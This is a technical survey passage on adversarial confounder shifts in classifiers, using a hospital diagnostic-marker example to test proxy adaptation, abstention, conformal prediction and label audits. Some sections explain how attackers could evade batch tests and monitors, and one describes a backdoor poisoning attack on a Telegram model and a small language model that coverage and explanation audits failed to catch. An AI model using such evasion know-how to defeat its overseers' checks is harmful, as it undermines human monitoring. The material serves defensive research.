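### A proxy in the marker example

Suppose the hospital records whether each patient lives in the district around the solvent plant, where 90% of exposed patients and 10% of unexposed patients live. Suppose also that the address provides no further information about the reading or the disease once exposure is known.

The hospital can learn these percentages without asking anyone about exposure. Almost all sick patients with readings around −3 are exposed, and 90% of patients in this group live in the district. Almost all sick patients with readings around +3 are unexposed, and 10% of patients in that group live there. This assumes that a single hidden cause explains the unusual readings.

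Adding the address as a model input is not enough. At 5% exposure, even a district resident with a negative reading is slightly more likely to be healthy than sick, so the model with the fewest training errors does not use the address. Its error after the attack is still 79.9%.

A better rule reverses the reading for everyone who lives in the district. It is wrong for the about 10% of unexposed patients who live there and the about 10% of exposed patients who do not. The overall error is about 10% at any exposure rate, and no other rule that uses only the reading and the address guarantees a lower error.

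| What the hospital uses | Error at 5% exposure | Error at 80% exposure | Highest error at any exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, cutoff at 0 | 5.1% | 79.9% | 99.9% |
| Reading, cutoff at −3.57 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Reading and the current exposure rate | 5.1% | 18.0% | 35.7% |
| Reading and each patient's district | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Reading and each patient's exposure | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

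### Recovering U from a proxy and a concept

The shortcut with sick patients works because diagnosis and reading together almost reveal exposure. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* handles cases in which they do not, but requires another recorded variable, a concept C. The concept carries all of the input's influence on the label, apart from what U contributes. A doctor's summary of a patient's record could play this role. The method has these steps:

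1. For one value of the concept, tabulate how often each input value occurs together with each proxy value. Make a second table that counts only cases with one particular label.
2. Compare the two tables. Both are mixtures over the same hidden groups, but the second weights each group by how often it has that label. An eigendecomposition, a standard matrix calculation, uses the difference to separate the groups and gives P(W given U).
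3. Use P(W given U) to work out P(U given X) and P(Y given X, U) in the old population.
4. Estimate the new distribution of U from unlabelled inputs, as the hospital did with negative readings, and apply the adjustment formula.

The calculation does not show which group is which, but the formula adds up over all groups, so their names don't matter.

For this to work, U must take a limited number of values, no more than the proxy or the input takes. The groups must have different label frequencies at the same value of the concept, and the proxy must depend only on U. Every value of U in the new population must also have occurred in the old one. The developer cannot test most of these conditions, because they concern U. The marker example does not meet them, since the reading is an effect of the disease and no concept lies between the two.

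In a simulation, the share of cases with U = 1 rose from 10% to 90%. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An unadapted model scored 0.69, and a neural network built on the method scored 0.81. Applying the adjustment formula with U recorded in training gave 0.92, the same as training on labelled data from the new population. The usual correction for covariate shift scored 0.33, worse than guessing. A version of the method that followed the proof more directly was sensitive to noise and did worse than the unadapted model when the proxy was noisiest.

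### Predicting without recovering U

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* avoids estimating U at all. It looks for a bridge function, which converts the distribution of the proxy into a prediction of the label. When several labelled populations are available, the bridge m must satisfy

E_r[Y given x] = Σ_w m(w, x) · P_r(w given x)

in every population r. The same m then applies to a new population, however common each value of U has become.

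The two clinics used earlier for anchor regression show how this works. Among patients with a reading of −3 at the clinic without any exposure, 10% live in the district and practically none are sick. At the clinic with 10% exposure, 23.3% of patients with that reading live in the district and 16.7% are sick. The line through these two points is

chance of disease = 1.25 × (share living in the district) − 12.5%

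After the attack, 80.2% of patients with this reading live in the district, so the formula gives 88%, which is correct. The formula works because both quantities are averages over exposed and unexposed patients, using the same weights, so every possible mix of the two groups lies on the same line. The hospital does not have to record or estimate exposure.

The method can be fragile because the clinics differ by only 13 percentage points in their share of district residents, and the hospital has to extrapolate another 57 points. A one-point error in the second clinic's disease rate becomes an error of about five points after the attack. If both clinics had the same exposure rate, the hospital would have only one data point and could not draw the line.

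In general, the method needs at least as many training populations as U has values, and at least as many proxy values. For a continuous U, the paper shows by example that a bridge can fit any finite number of populations and still fail in the next one. Another version of the method needs only one training population but requires a concept. Both versions need proxies from the new population, and the second also needs concepts from it.

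With three simulated training populations and 9,600 unlabelled cases from a new one, the method scored an AUROC of 0.88 on the first of three tasks. The best alternative scored 0.81, and a model trained on the new population scored 0.94. The method's lead over the alternatives was much smaller on the other two tasks. The paper also tested the method on chest X-rays, with patient age as the proxy and the radiologist's report as the concept. The version that used a concept recovered much of the lost performance, but the version that used several populations failed, possibly because it had only two and they were similar.

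### One proxy and no concept

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one proxy, and only in training. The model uses the proxy to estimate P(U given X) and trains a separate predictor for each value of U. At prediction time, it estimates the new distribution of U from unlabelled inputs and reweights the predictors to match. Data from several sources can replace the proxy, and only one source needs labels.

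To do without a concept, they assume that for every value of U, some input makes that value likely, with a probability of at least η, where η is above one half. The error in the recovered P(U given X) is then at most of the order of

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This expression is 0.06 at η = 0.95 but 2 at η = 0.6, where it is useless as a bound because a probability never exceeds 1. The marker example fails the condition because exposure is at most about 9% likely at every reading in the training data.

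Prashant and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable for inputs with many features, such as photographs, because η approaches 1 if each further feature adds enough information about U. This is plausible, but it means the guarantee is strongest when the input practically reveals U. The threat is smaller in that case, because P(Y given X) hardly changes when U shifts and a sufficiently good model would not need to adapt.

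### Imperfect proxies

A proxy may not distinguish some values of U. In the drone example from Rahiminasab and colleagues, an inspector gives the same rating to several manufacturers whose quality differs. The researchers put values of U in the same class if they produce the same distribution of the proxy, and prove that the data can still determine a single predictor. The proof requires the training populations to mix the classes in sufficiently different ways, and the proxy to capture the differences in U that matter for the outcome.

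Their proof shows that all bridge functions that fit the training populations give the same result for the new one. That result can still be wrong if an attacker changes the mix within a class. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have been exposed to the harmful solvent and another 5% to a harmless one, and both groups are equally likely to live in the district. An attacker who replaces the harmless solvent with the harmful one doubles the hospital's error from 5% to 10% without changing the share of district residents. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that their approach fails if the variation that matters for the outcome lies within a single class.

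The PQAL method also chooses which cases to ask an expert about, preferring those whose proxy is hardest to predict. In most of the tests it made 60 queries, and two in five of them returned the true label as well as the proxy. Under the largest shift in the first simulated dataset, PQAL's mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the bridge method from *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* and 0.73 for ordinary training with a few labels from the new population. A version with access to all the new data reached 0.20.

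PQAL beat the older bridge method, but it received about 24 labels from the new population, while the older method apparently received none. It also beat the method by Prashant and colleagues, though on data with a continuous confounder, which that method does not claim to handle. The confounders, proxies and outcomes were artificially generated in every dataset.

| Method | Extra data in training | Data from the new population |
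|---|---|---|
| *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* | Proxy and concept | Unlabelled inputs |
| *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, one population | Proxy and concept | Inputs, proxies and concepts |
| *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, several populations | Proxy | Inputs and proxies |
| Prashant and colleagues | Proxy, or several sources | Unlabelled inputs |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Proxy in several populations | Inputs, some proxies and a few labels |

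### What if the attacker also influences the proxy?

All of these methods assume that P(W given U) stays the same. Rahiminasab and colleagues say their method can also fail if this distribution changes, but they have accidental changes in mind. An attacker has a reason to change it deliberately, and may be able to do so without falsifying any records.

In the marker example, the attacker could release the solvent in a different district, or redirect exposed patients who live elsewhere. Suppose exposure rises to 80% but only 15% of the exposed patients live near the plant. The overall share of district residents would be 14%, the same as before the attack, so a hospital that relied on addresses would still estimate exposure at 5%. Even though every address and reading is true, the rule that reverses readings for district residents would be wrong for 70% of patients.

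The readings would still reveal the attack, because 82% of them would be negative, which implies 80% exposure. A hospital that made both estimates would notice that they conflict. To avoid detection, the attacker could choose exposed patients so that only 52.5% of them had negative readings. The overall share of negative readings would then be 52%, as in training, and neither estimate would change.

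A weak proxy is easier to exploit. If 90% of exposed patients and 10% of the others live in the district, falsifying 1% of the addresses can change the estimated exposure rate by 1.25 percentage points. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the same falsification can change it by 10 points. Both cases meet the identifying conditions, which only require the two percentages to differ.

Methods that need only unlabelled inputs from the new population are safe from tampering with its proxies. An attacker can still corrupt the proxies in the training data, or manipulate the inputs by sending more healthy patients. Fixed rules have a simpler guarantee against falsified records. If attackers can alter the proxy for at most a share s of patients, the district rule's error is at most about 10% + s. The hospital can keep s small by choosing a proxy that it measures itself, such as a blood test for the solvent,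 instead of one that patients or referring clinics report. Attackers would also find it harder to defeat a blood test by choosing where the exposed patients live.

### Attacks that end before the data arrive

Adapting to a new population takes time. With 100 readings taken after the attack, the hospital's estimate of the exposure rate would be within about 19 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. That estimate is precise enough to show that exposure has passed 36% and that the rule should change, but by then the hospital would have misdiagnosed about 80 of those 100 patients.

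A shorter attack could go undetected. If the hospital bases its estimate on the last 1,000 patients and the attacker raises exposure for only 100 of them, the average exposure across the 1,000 is 12.5%. The hospital would keep its rule and again be wrong for about 80 of the 100 attacked patients.

An attacker who can see when the hospital adapts can also reverse the shift. Once the hospital predicts disease for everybody, its error is 18% if exposure stays at 80%, but 48% if the attacker brings exposure back to 5%. By always switching just after the hospital does, the attacker can keep the error between 48% and 80%. The cutoff at −3.57 and the district rule use no data from the new population, so timing gives the attacker no advantage against either.

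## Can a system detect the shift and abstain?

A model that may decline to answer can limit its errors even on inputs that an attacker chose freely, as long as every input keeps the label it would have had in training. A confounder shift breaks this condition. In the marker example, a test on the readings can detect a change but cannot distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one, and in one variant the readings do not change. The correct diagnoses of about ten patients would reveal the attack in both cases.

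### Learning with arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) asked in *Beyond Perturbations* what a learner can guarantee when test inputs may come from anywhere. Without further help, it can guarantee nothing, because an attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. They therefore let the learner see the unlabeled test inputs and then choose which ones to abstain on.

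A simple example is an unknown interval on the number line, where points inside are positive and points outside are negative. If the training data contain positive points, everything between the outermost two must be positive, and everything beyond the nearest negative point on either side must be negative. Only the two gaps between these regions remain uncertain, and a learner that abstains there makes no errors.

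If all the training points are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner then abstains in every gap that holds more than k test points and predicts negative elsewhere, so it makes at most k errors. It needs the test inputs for this, because many test points in a small gap suggest a shift even if each point looks ordinary on its own.

The Rejectron algorithm extends this idea to any class C of rules:

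1. Choose the rule h in C that makes the fewest errors on the training data.
2. Look for a rival rule c in C that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs that remain.

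Suppose the true rule f belongs to C, so that h makes no training errors. Then f agrees with h on the training inputs and is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those it still accepts, f would qualify in step 3 and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm rarely abstains on ordinary inputs because it never abstains on a training input, and new inputs from the same source mostly fall in the same regions.

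With n training inputs and n test inputs, the share of errors on the attacker's inputs and the share of abstentions on ordinary inputs are both at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of C, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 2.7%. The attacker may study h before choosing the inputs. Abstentions on the attacker's inputs have no fixed limit, since an attacker can send nothing but strange inputs.

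Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version on handwritten letters. It trains a second model to distinguish test pictures from training pictures and abstains on those that clearly come from the test set. Their attacker found pictures that the letter classifier misclassified and submitted thousands of near-copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, which sets its rule for abstaining without using the test inputs, accepted many of the copies and misclassified them. The simple version kept both errors and unnecessary abstentions low.

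### When the labelling rule changes

The theorem assumes that the same rule f gives the correct labels in training and in testing, and Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly leave aside problems in which f changes. Their attacker can submit any input but cannot change its correct label. A confounder shift changes correct labels, as when a reading of −3 starts to indicate disease instead of health.

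Rejectron would accept nearly every patient and be wrong about 80% of them. It abstains on negative readings only if it finds a rival rule that labels them differently from the hospital's rule but agrees with that rule on the training data. Negative readings rose from 52% of the training data to 82% of the new data, a factor of only 1.6, and no other range of readings grew by a larger factor. A rival that disagrees with the hospital's rule on many new patients therefore also disagrees with it on many training patients, so the algorithm discards it.

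Testing each input for novelty fails for the same reason. Suppose the hospital flags any reading whose distance from zero would be among the most unusual 1% in training. It would still flag 1% of patients after the attack, because exposure leaves these distances unchanged. Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't help either. If the hospital abstained on the 30% of patients closest to the cutoff, about 80% of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

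Goldwasser and colleagues also considered the weaker assumption that some rule in C has an error of at most η both before and after the change. They proved that a learner cannot then guarantee that errors and ordinary abstentions will both stay below √(η/8). In the marker example, the smallest possible η is 35.7%, the error of the rule with its cutoff at −3.57, so the limit is 21%.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved a more detailed bound on the share of new inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong:

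error ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error) / r + ε

Here r is the share of ordinary inputs on which the learner may abstain, and λ_train and λ_test are the error rates, before and after the change, of the single rule with the lowest total error across the two. In the marker example, that rule reports disease for everybody, so λ_train is 48% and λ_test is 18%. The bound is about 18% + 53%/r, which is below 100% only if the hospital lets the learner abstain on more than 65% of its ordinary patients.

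The main advance in this work is a much faster algorithm for each of several standard classes of rules. The algorithm repeatedly looks for groups of inputs that the model gives the same label and that are far more common in the new data than in the old, and it abstains on them. The marker example contains no such group.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Readings that look ordinary one at a time can still be unusual as a group. The attack reduces the share of positive readings from 48% to 18%. A hospital could detect this quickly by sounding an alarm whenever a batch of 30 consecutive readings includes at most 8 positives or at least 21. Fewer than 5% of ordinary batches would cause an alarm, compared with 92% of batches during the attack.

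A batch of photographs is harder to summarise in a single number. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the features that a classifier computes for a batch of new pictures with those for a reference set of ordinary ones. To control false alarms, the method pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and measures the difference between the halves each time. It raises an alarm only if the difference between the original two sets exceeds nearly all of these random differences.

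An earlier measure, which compares average features, detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 pictures but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD instead compares how widely the features are spread and how they respond to random noise. It detected almost every batch of ten pictures that attackers had altered by up to 4 brightness steps.

USAD checks for signs of tampering, which genuine inputs from a shifted population may not show. In the marker example, the variance of the readings falls from 10.0 to 6.3, so a measure of spread might detect the shift. The response to noise would not change, because the readings are just as far from the cutoff as before. Zhou and colleagues also note that their test detects differences between distributions rather than hostile intent, so harmless changes can trigger it too.

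After an alarm, the hospital would want to know how many of its answers are wrong. The usual estimate under covariate shift, importance weighting, reweights the old cases to match the new readings. In training, 8.7% of the answers for negative readings and 1.0% of those for positive readings were wrong, so the estimate is

0.82 × 8.7% + 0.18 × 1.0% = 7.3%

The true error is 79.9%. A hospital that believed the estimate would see the alarm as a minor matter and keep using the model.

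An attack can also leave the distribution of the input readings unchanged. In the variant used earlier for the Wasserstein distance, exposure reverses the marker but makes nobody ill, so half the readings are around +3 and half around −3 at every exposure rate. The error still rises from 5.1% to 79.9%, but any test that uses only the inputs would raise an alarm equally often before and after the attack, however many readings the hospital collected.

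### Refusing the whole population

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop using the model for everybody. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied learners that can do this. The learner receives labelled cases from the old population and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It either rejects the new population or accepts it and supplies a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

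- **Soundness.** If the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the new population is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts.

One such learner compares moments, which are averages of products of input variables, such as x₁ or x₁²x₂. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between the populations, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose average squared difference is small. This average is a combination of moments, so if the moments match, it remains small in the new population.

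In the original marker example, the average reading moves from −0.12 to −1.92, so the learner would reject the new population and no patient would get a wrong answer from the model. In the variant where exposure makes nobody ill, completeness requires the learner to accept, and 80% of its answers would be wrong.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the soundness guarantee above assumes that one rule labels both populations perfectly. Without that assumption, the guaranteed error is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. In the variant, λ is 85%. Klivans and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ. The hospital cannot estimate λ from readings alone, so it would not know that the guarantee had become useless.

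The moment test can also reject populations that differ from the old one by a tiny, harmless amount, which would let an attacker shut down the model with little effort. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives learners that accept populations within a total variation distance of the old one proportional to ε. These learners remove regions that consist almost entirely of outliers and check that the averages of squared polynomials have not become much larger, rather than requiring equal moments. Another version abstains on individual inputs, and the share of the new population it abstains on is at most the total variation distance plus ε.

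An attacker can shift the data undetected within the system's tolerance, and a hidden confounder can make that shift larger than it looks. In the marker example, a rise of one percentage point in exposure raises the share of negative readings by only 0.4 points. If the hospital tolerated a 5-point change in that share, an attacker could raise exposure by 12.5 points, and the error would rise from 5.1% to 17.6% without triggering an alarm.

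### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In a problem with two labels, a set that contains both amounts to abstaining. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model:

1. Set aside n labelled calibration cases that the model has not trained on.
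2. Give each one a score s(x, y) that measures how badly its label fits the model's prediction.
3. Add a score of infinity to the list, and take as the cutoff the smallest score that is at least as large as 95% of the list.
4. For a new input x, include every label y whose score s(x, y) does not exceed the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The set therefore contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. This coverage is an average over all patients and can be much lower in a particular group.

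The hospital could use −xy as the score, which is large when the reading contradicts the diagnosis. With a 95% target, the sets would contain both diagnoses for only 0.5% of patients. Almost all the sets that missed the correct diagnosis would be for exposed patients. After the attack, only 20% of the sets would contain the correct diagnosis.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts the method to a population with different inputs. It weights each calibration score by w(x), the input's frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar construction for label shift. If w is unknown, a developer can train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and calculate w from its probabilities. Ai and Ren bound the loss of coverage from estimating w by the average error in the estimated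 weights.

Large weights make the method less precise. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of inputs becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. Bounds based on the largest weight then treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. The hospital avoids this problem because its largest weight is 1.6, but its weights correct only for the change in the readings. The weighted sets would contain both labels for 31% of patients. They would contain the correct diagnosis for 45% of patients, while the target is 95%.

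Ai and Ren also allow the distribution of labels given inputs to change. Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal this change, so their method estimates the weights from data but assumes that, at every x, the f-divergence between the old and new distributions of Y is at most ρ. It then calibrates to a higher coverage, so that enough remains after the worst allowed change. With total variation as the divergence, a target of 95% becomes 95% + ρ. In the marker example, the chance of disease at a reading of −3 rises by 79 percentage points, so ρ must be at least 0.79. The adjusted target then exceeds 100%, and every patient's set must contain both labels.

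Sensitivity models set a different kind of limit. They come from research on treatment effects, where they limit how much a hidden confounder could distort a comparison between treated and untreated people. In the form that Ai and Ren discuss, no outcome may become more than Γ times as likely or as unlikely at any given input:

1/Γ ≤ q(y given x) / p(y given x) ≤ Γ

Prediction sets that miss the correct label can then become at most Γ times as common as they were under the old relation between Y and X. To keep 95% coverage, the hospital can calibrate for a miss rate of 5%/Γ instead of 5%. In the marker example, the chance of being healthy at a reading of +3 rises from 1.0% to 44%, so Γ must be about 43.

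| Method, with a 95% target | Patients given both labels | Sets containing the correct diagnosis after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 0.5% | 20% |
| Weighted for the new readings | 31% | 45% |
| Weighted, Γ = 2 | 66% | 73% |
| Weighted, Γ = 43 | 98% | 99% |

With the right Γ, the guarantee holds, but almost no patients get a diagnosis. At Γ = 2, the hospital would already abstain on two thirds of its patients, and coverage would still fall well short of the target. The hospital can't tell from the readings which value is right, so Γ poses the same difficulty as the limits on the size of the shift.

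### Can coverage or explanations reveal an attack?

An attack can succeed while measured coverage remains exactly on target. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward most. The attacker added a rare phrase to some widely forwarded messages in the training data, so the model learned to treat the phrase as a sign of popularity. The attacker then added the phrase to other messages when the model was in use.

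As the share of altered messages in the widely forwarded class rose from 0 to 80%, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Conformal coverage stayed at its 90% target. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% because the phrase made the altered data easier to classify. The result was similar when the researchers calibrated the model on clean data. Coverage describes performance on the calibration population, and the clean data never contained the phrase.

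They also proved a general version of this result. Two models can give identical predictions on every case in the calibration population and differ only in how they use a feature that is always zero there. No measure based on those predictions can distinguish them, yet one fails once the feature becomes active. The researchers therefore recommend also monitoring a model's explanations (how much weight it gives each feature).

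In the Telegram experiment, the change in these weights correlated with the attack's success (0.79). But the measure of change rose only from 0.10 to 0.18, and the limit previously used for the same kind of model was 0.20, so even the strongest attack would not have triggered an alarm. In a similar test on a small language model, the attack succeeded almost every time, and neither coverage nor an audit of explanations on clean inputs revealed it.

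The Telegram attacker tampers with both the training data and the inputs, so the attack is not a confounder shift. Monitoring explanations would be even less useful against a confounder shift, because the attacker does not change the model. The hospital's model bases its answer on the sign of the reading before and after the attack. Even a perfect explanation of that answer would not reveal that the marker's meaning had changed.

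Shakhovska and colleagues had more success with gradual, unintended shifts. They combined measures of input change, explanation change and uncertainty into a monitor that needs no new labels. When the model answered only the 70% of cases the monitor rated safest, its error fell from 29% to 23% on Telegram messages and from 32% to 27% on Reddit posts about the climate. This is useful for ordinary drift, in which unusual inputs also tend to be harder. But an attacker who shifts a hidden cause can choose a shift in which unusual inputs are not harder, as in the marker example.

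### How many labels would reveal the attack?

Checking the model's answers against correct diagnoses measures its error directly. Suppose the hospital picks patients at random and gives them a slower, definitive test. Before the attack, the model misdiagnoses about 5.1% of them, and afterwards about 79.9%. If the hospital checks ten patients and sounds an alarm when at least four answers are wrong, the chances of a false alarm and of missing the attack are each about 0.1%. If it checks only four patients and sounds an alarm when at least two answers are wrong, the false-alarm rate is 1.5% and the detection rate is 97%.

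These numbers are the same in the variant where exposure makes nobody ill, although no test on the readings can detect that attack. They do not depend on knowing what U is. For example, an audit would catch an attacker who searches for failures and submits them in large numbers, because it counts errors whatever their cause.

Detecting smaller shifts requires many more labels. The next table gives the approximate number needed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of about 95%.

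| Exposure after the attack | Error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 300 |
| 20% | 20.1% | 50 |
| 80% | 79.9% | 4 |

An audit can also provide a guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the hospital checks m patients:

error ≤ error in the audit + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

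If 5% of answers were wrong in an audit of 300 patients, the error over all patients in that period would be at most about 12%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds however large the shift is and needs no causal model, but only if the hospital chooses the audited patients at random from everyone who arrived in the period and keeps attackers from influencing that choice or the definitive test.

Many hospitals would find it easier to confirm only positive results, since those patients return for treatment anyway. In the marker example, this would still reveal the attack, because the share of positive results that are wrong rises from 1% to 44%. But it would understate the damage, as 88% of patients with negative results are sick.

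The main weakness of an audit is delay. If the hospital checks one patient in twenty, it needs about 200 patients to collect ten labels, and by then it will have misdiagnosed about 160 of them. If results take a month to arrive, the errors continue for another month. A batch test on the readings can shorten this delay when the attack changes them. After an alarm, the hospital could withhold the model's answers and send the next ten patients straight to the definitive test. If an attack leaves the readings unchanged, the hospital would have to check a larger share of patients all the time.
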